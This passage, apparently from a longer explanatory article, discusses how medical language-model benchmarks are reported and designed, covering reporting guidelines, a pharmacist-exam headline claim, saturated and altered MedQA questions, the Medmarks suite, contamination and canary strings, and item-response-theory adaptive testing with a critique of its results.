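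The third, CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool), is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of parents' questions about vitamin D, CHART also emphasizes how the researchers developed their prompts, what they used as the correct answers, whether they archived the responses, and which responses could cause harm. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a CHART-based study of nutrition advice, compared the chatbots as products and recorded how their interfaces were set up. This is sensible because a company may change the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

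A study can report refusals in one sentence. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* reports that none of five models refused any of the 20 questions. Without that figure, a reader could not tell whether the researchers had counted any refusals as wrong answers or dropped them.

It is too early to say whether the guidelines work. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies from before and after TRIPOD-LLM appeared. The share of studies that gave the exact model version hardly changed, from 27% to 29%, and the share that gave full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. But the later group covers only about five months, so the researchers had probably finished most of those studies before they could read the guideline.

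McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version of the model, which the company does not update, and asking each question in a new session so that earlier questions cannot influence the answer. They also recommend repeating each question with the same settings. Many studies of chatbot websites can't use a locked version because the company decides which version users get.

### A headline claim, written out in full

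A typical headline is "GPT-4 passed the Japanese pharmacist licensing examination". Sato and Ogasawara were more careful, giving the year and mentioning the diagrams in their paper's title. The table expands the headline into a complete statement.

| Headline | Complete statement |
|---|---|
| "GPT-4" | GPT-4 as ChatGPT users had it in November 2023, with image input. The exact version and its training cutoff belong here too. |
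| "passed" | It met the overall pass mark of 434 points out of 690 and the minimums for the essential items. Nobody outside the ministry could check the limit on prohibited choices. |
| "the Japanese pharmacist licensing examination" | The 107th paper, from February 2022, in Japanese. All 345 items count, including those with diagrams. Item 328 has no official answer and counts as correct. |
| *No score* | 250 of 345 correct (72.5%), with a margin of error of about 4.7 points either way. On the 61 items with diagrams, 22 correct. |
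| *No method* | No special prompting. A two-answer item needs both answers. There is one published total, so the variation between runs is unknown. |
| *No comparison* | Candidates who reported their own scores averaged 68.2%. |

Whether the questions could have been in the model's training data depends on which version of GPT-4 answered them. The examination took place in February 2022, after the older GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021 but before GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff of April 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in the same month the model was tested.

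### Retiring, altering and replacing old questions

Even a well-reported score is of little use if every strong model gets nearly the same one. The testing company Vals AI has archived its *MedQA* benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. In April 2026, its results page still listed OpenAI's o1 first with 96.5%, more than a year after the model's release, and the next seven models were within half a point. With about 2,000 questions, the margin of error is about 0.8 points, so the order of those eight models means almost nothing.

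Vals AI explains the decision by stating that almost all recently released models score above 95%, but only 13 of the 95 models in its own table do. Several 2026 releases scored lower, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.1%. MedQA no longer distinguishes the very best models from one another, but it still distinguishes the smaller ones that a hospital might run itself, such as Llama 3.1 8B at 62.6%. Retiring it entirely would also end a record of progress that goes back years.

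Researchers can also alter old questions, as the Polish study did by removing combined answer options. Vals AI added racial stereotypes to MedQA questions without changing the right answer, for example by describing a patient as hostile or distrustful. The two most clearly affected models were Llama 3.1 70B and the top-ranked o1, whose scores fell significantly for all five racial groups. Since one of those groups was white patients, part of the drop may come from the distracting sentence rather than racial bias. Altering questions takes little work, but the official pass mark and human scores no longer apply to them.

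A test can be so hard that it distinguishes between models almost as poorly as a very easy one. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 public medical benchmarks. The average score was 78% on MedQA and 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions that was the hardest of the tests a program can mark. Large models averaged about 29% on MedXpertQA and the smallest about 15%, a gap of 14 points. On a medium-difficulty test of medical codes, the gap was 53 points.

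### Combining many tests

Medmarks is a *benchmark suite*, a collection of tests that researchers run together. Its tasks include answering exam questions, doing medical calculations, correcting errors in clinical notes and answering patients' questions. Warner and colleagues rank the models by *win rate*, roughly how often a model beats the others, in an average that gives the tests different weights.

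A model that is good at only one kind of question is less likely to do well on a suite of tests, but an overall rank can still mislead. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the tests with fixed answers and eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, which other models graded. McKinney and colleagues point out that an overall score on MedHELM, a suite of 121 clinical tasks, can hide large differences between tasks. A win rate also depends on which other models took part, so it cannot show whether a model is good enough to use.

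Medmarks includes a check that most single studies leave out. Warner and colleagues ran nearly every multiple-choice test three times, twice with the options shuffled. On M-ARC, a small set of questions, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between runs. When they repeated the test with the options in the same order each time, the variation fell to 2 points, so the order of the options affected the score more than ordinary randomness did.

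Everything in Medmarks is public, so anyone can repeat the tests, but developers can also train on them. Warner and colleagues encourage training on eight of the benchmarks, which have separate questions for that purpose, and show that it improves a small model. The improvement may be real medical learning, but it makes later scores on the same benchmarks harder to interpret. Warner and colleagues point out that much of MedHELM's data, by contrast, is private, so outsiders can't reproduce its results.

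### Secret questions

Testers can avoid contamination by keeping questions private or by using new ones, though new questions lose this advantage once they are published. Chen and colleagues suggest that builders of public benchmarks include a distinctive string of characters, called a *canary string*. Developers can then find the file and leave it out of their training data, but only if they search for the string.

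Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a secret bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from China's national test for medical undergraduates. They reached the commercial models over the internet, so the questions went to the companies' servers, and the testers have to trust the companies not to train on them.

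### How adaptive testing works

Zheng and colleagues also wanted to make testing cheaper. In *computerized adaptive testing*, a program chooses each question according to how the test taker has done so far. It relies on *item response theory*, which puts the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers on the same scale. Zheng and colleagues used the two-parameter version, in which the chance of a correct answer is:

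> P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Responses from more than 40,000 medical students determined *a* and *b* for each question, on a scale where 0 is the average student's ability and each unit is one standard deviation.

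A question tells the tester most when the result is hard to predict. Its *information* is:

> I = a² × P × (1 − P)

In an invented example, a model with an ability of 2 answers two questions, both with a discrimination of 1. One has a difficulty of 0, so the model has an 88% chance of getting it right, and the question's information is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. The other has a difficulty of 2, so the chance is 50% and the information is 0.25. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information). Reducing it to 0.316, the level that Zheng and colleagues chose, requires a total of 10, or about 40 of the harder questions or 95 of the easier ones.

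The test begins with a random question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that gives the most information at that level. It stops when the standard error of the estimate is low enough.

### What the adaptive test saved, and how well it agreed

Zheng and colleagues gave 38 models both the full bank and the adaptive test. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, 1.3% of the bank. It cut the average time per model from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes and reduced token use by 98%.

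Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise score. In a simulation, the adaptive method needed 58 questions on average to reach the target precision, while random selection needed 89. Random selection alone would therefore have saved about 97% of the questions, and adaptive selection cut the number still needed by about a third.

Ability estimates from the full and adaptive tests had a correlation of 0.988 and put all 38 models in exactly the same order. This agreement is implausibly close. About half of the neighbouring models in the ranking were less than 0.05 apart on the full test, while the adaptive test stops at a standard error of about 0.3, so chance alone should have swapped many of them. Given the spread of the models' abilities, errors of that size would produce a correlation of about 0.93, which would still be enough to sort models into strong, middling and weak. The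 published figures do not explain the identical rankings.

The bank is also too easy for the strongest models. Most of its questions have a difficulty close to 0, and the hardest is at 1.44, while o1's ability on the full bank was 2.25. A well-matched adaptive test gives the test taker about a 50% chance on each question, but o1 got 90% of its questions right. It needed 73 questions, compared with about 23 for models at the level of the average student. Models from late 2026 would probably need even more, and the test would have trouble telling them apart.

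Zheng and colleagues caution that the test cannot replace a safety check. Language models sometimes answer difficult questions correctly and miss basic ones, and a short test that has placed a model at a high level will rarely return to basic questions. The researchers suggest adding a fixed set of safety questions that every model must answer. This pattern of errors also weakens the theory behind the scores, because the difficulty ratings come from students, and a question that is easy for students may not be easy for a model.

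Zheng and colleagues plan to publish their program, but the questions are confidential, and other researchers need permission to see them. This protects the test from contamination but makes it difficult for anyone else to find out why the two rankings matched perfectly.
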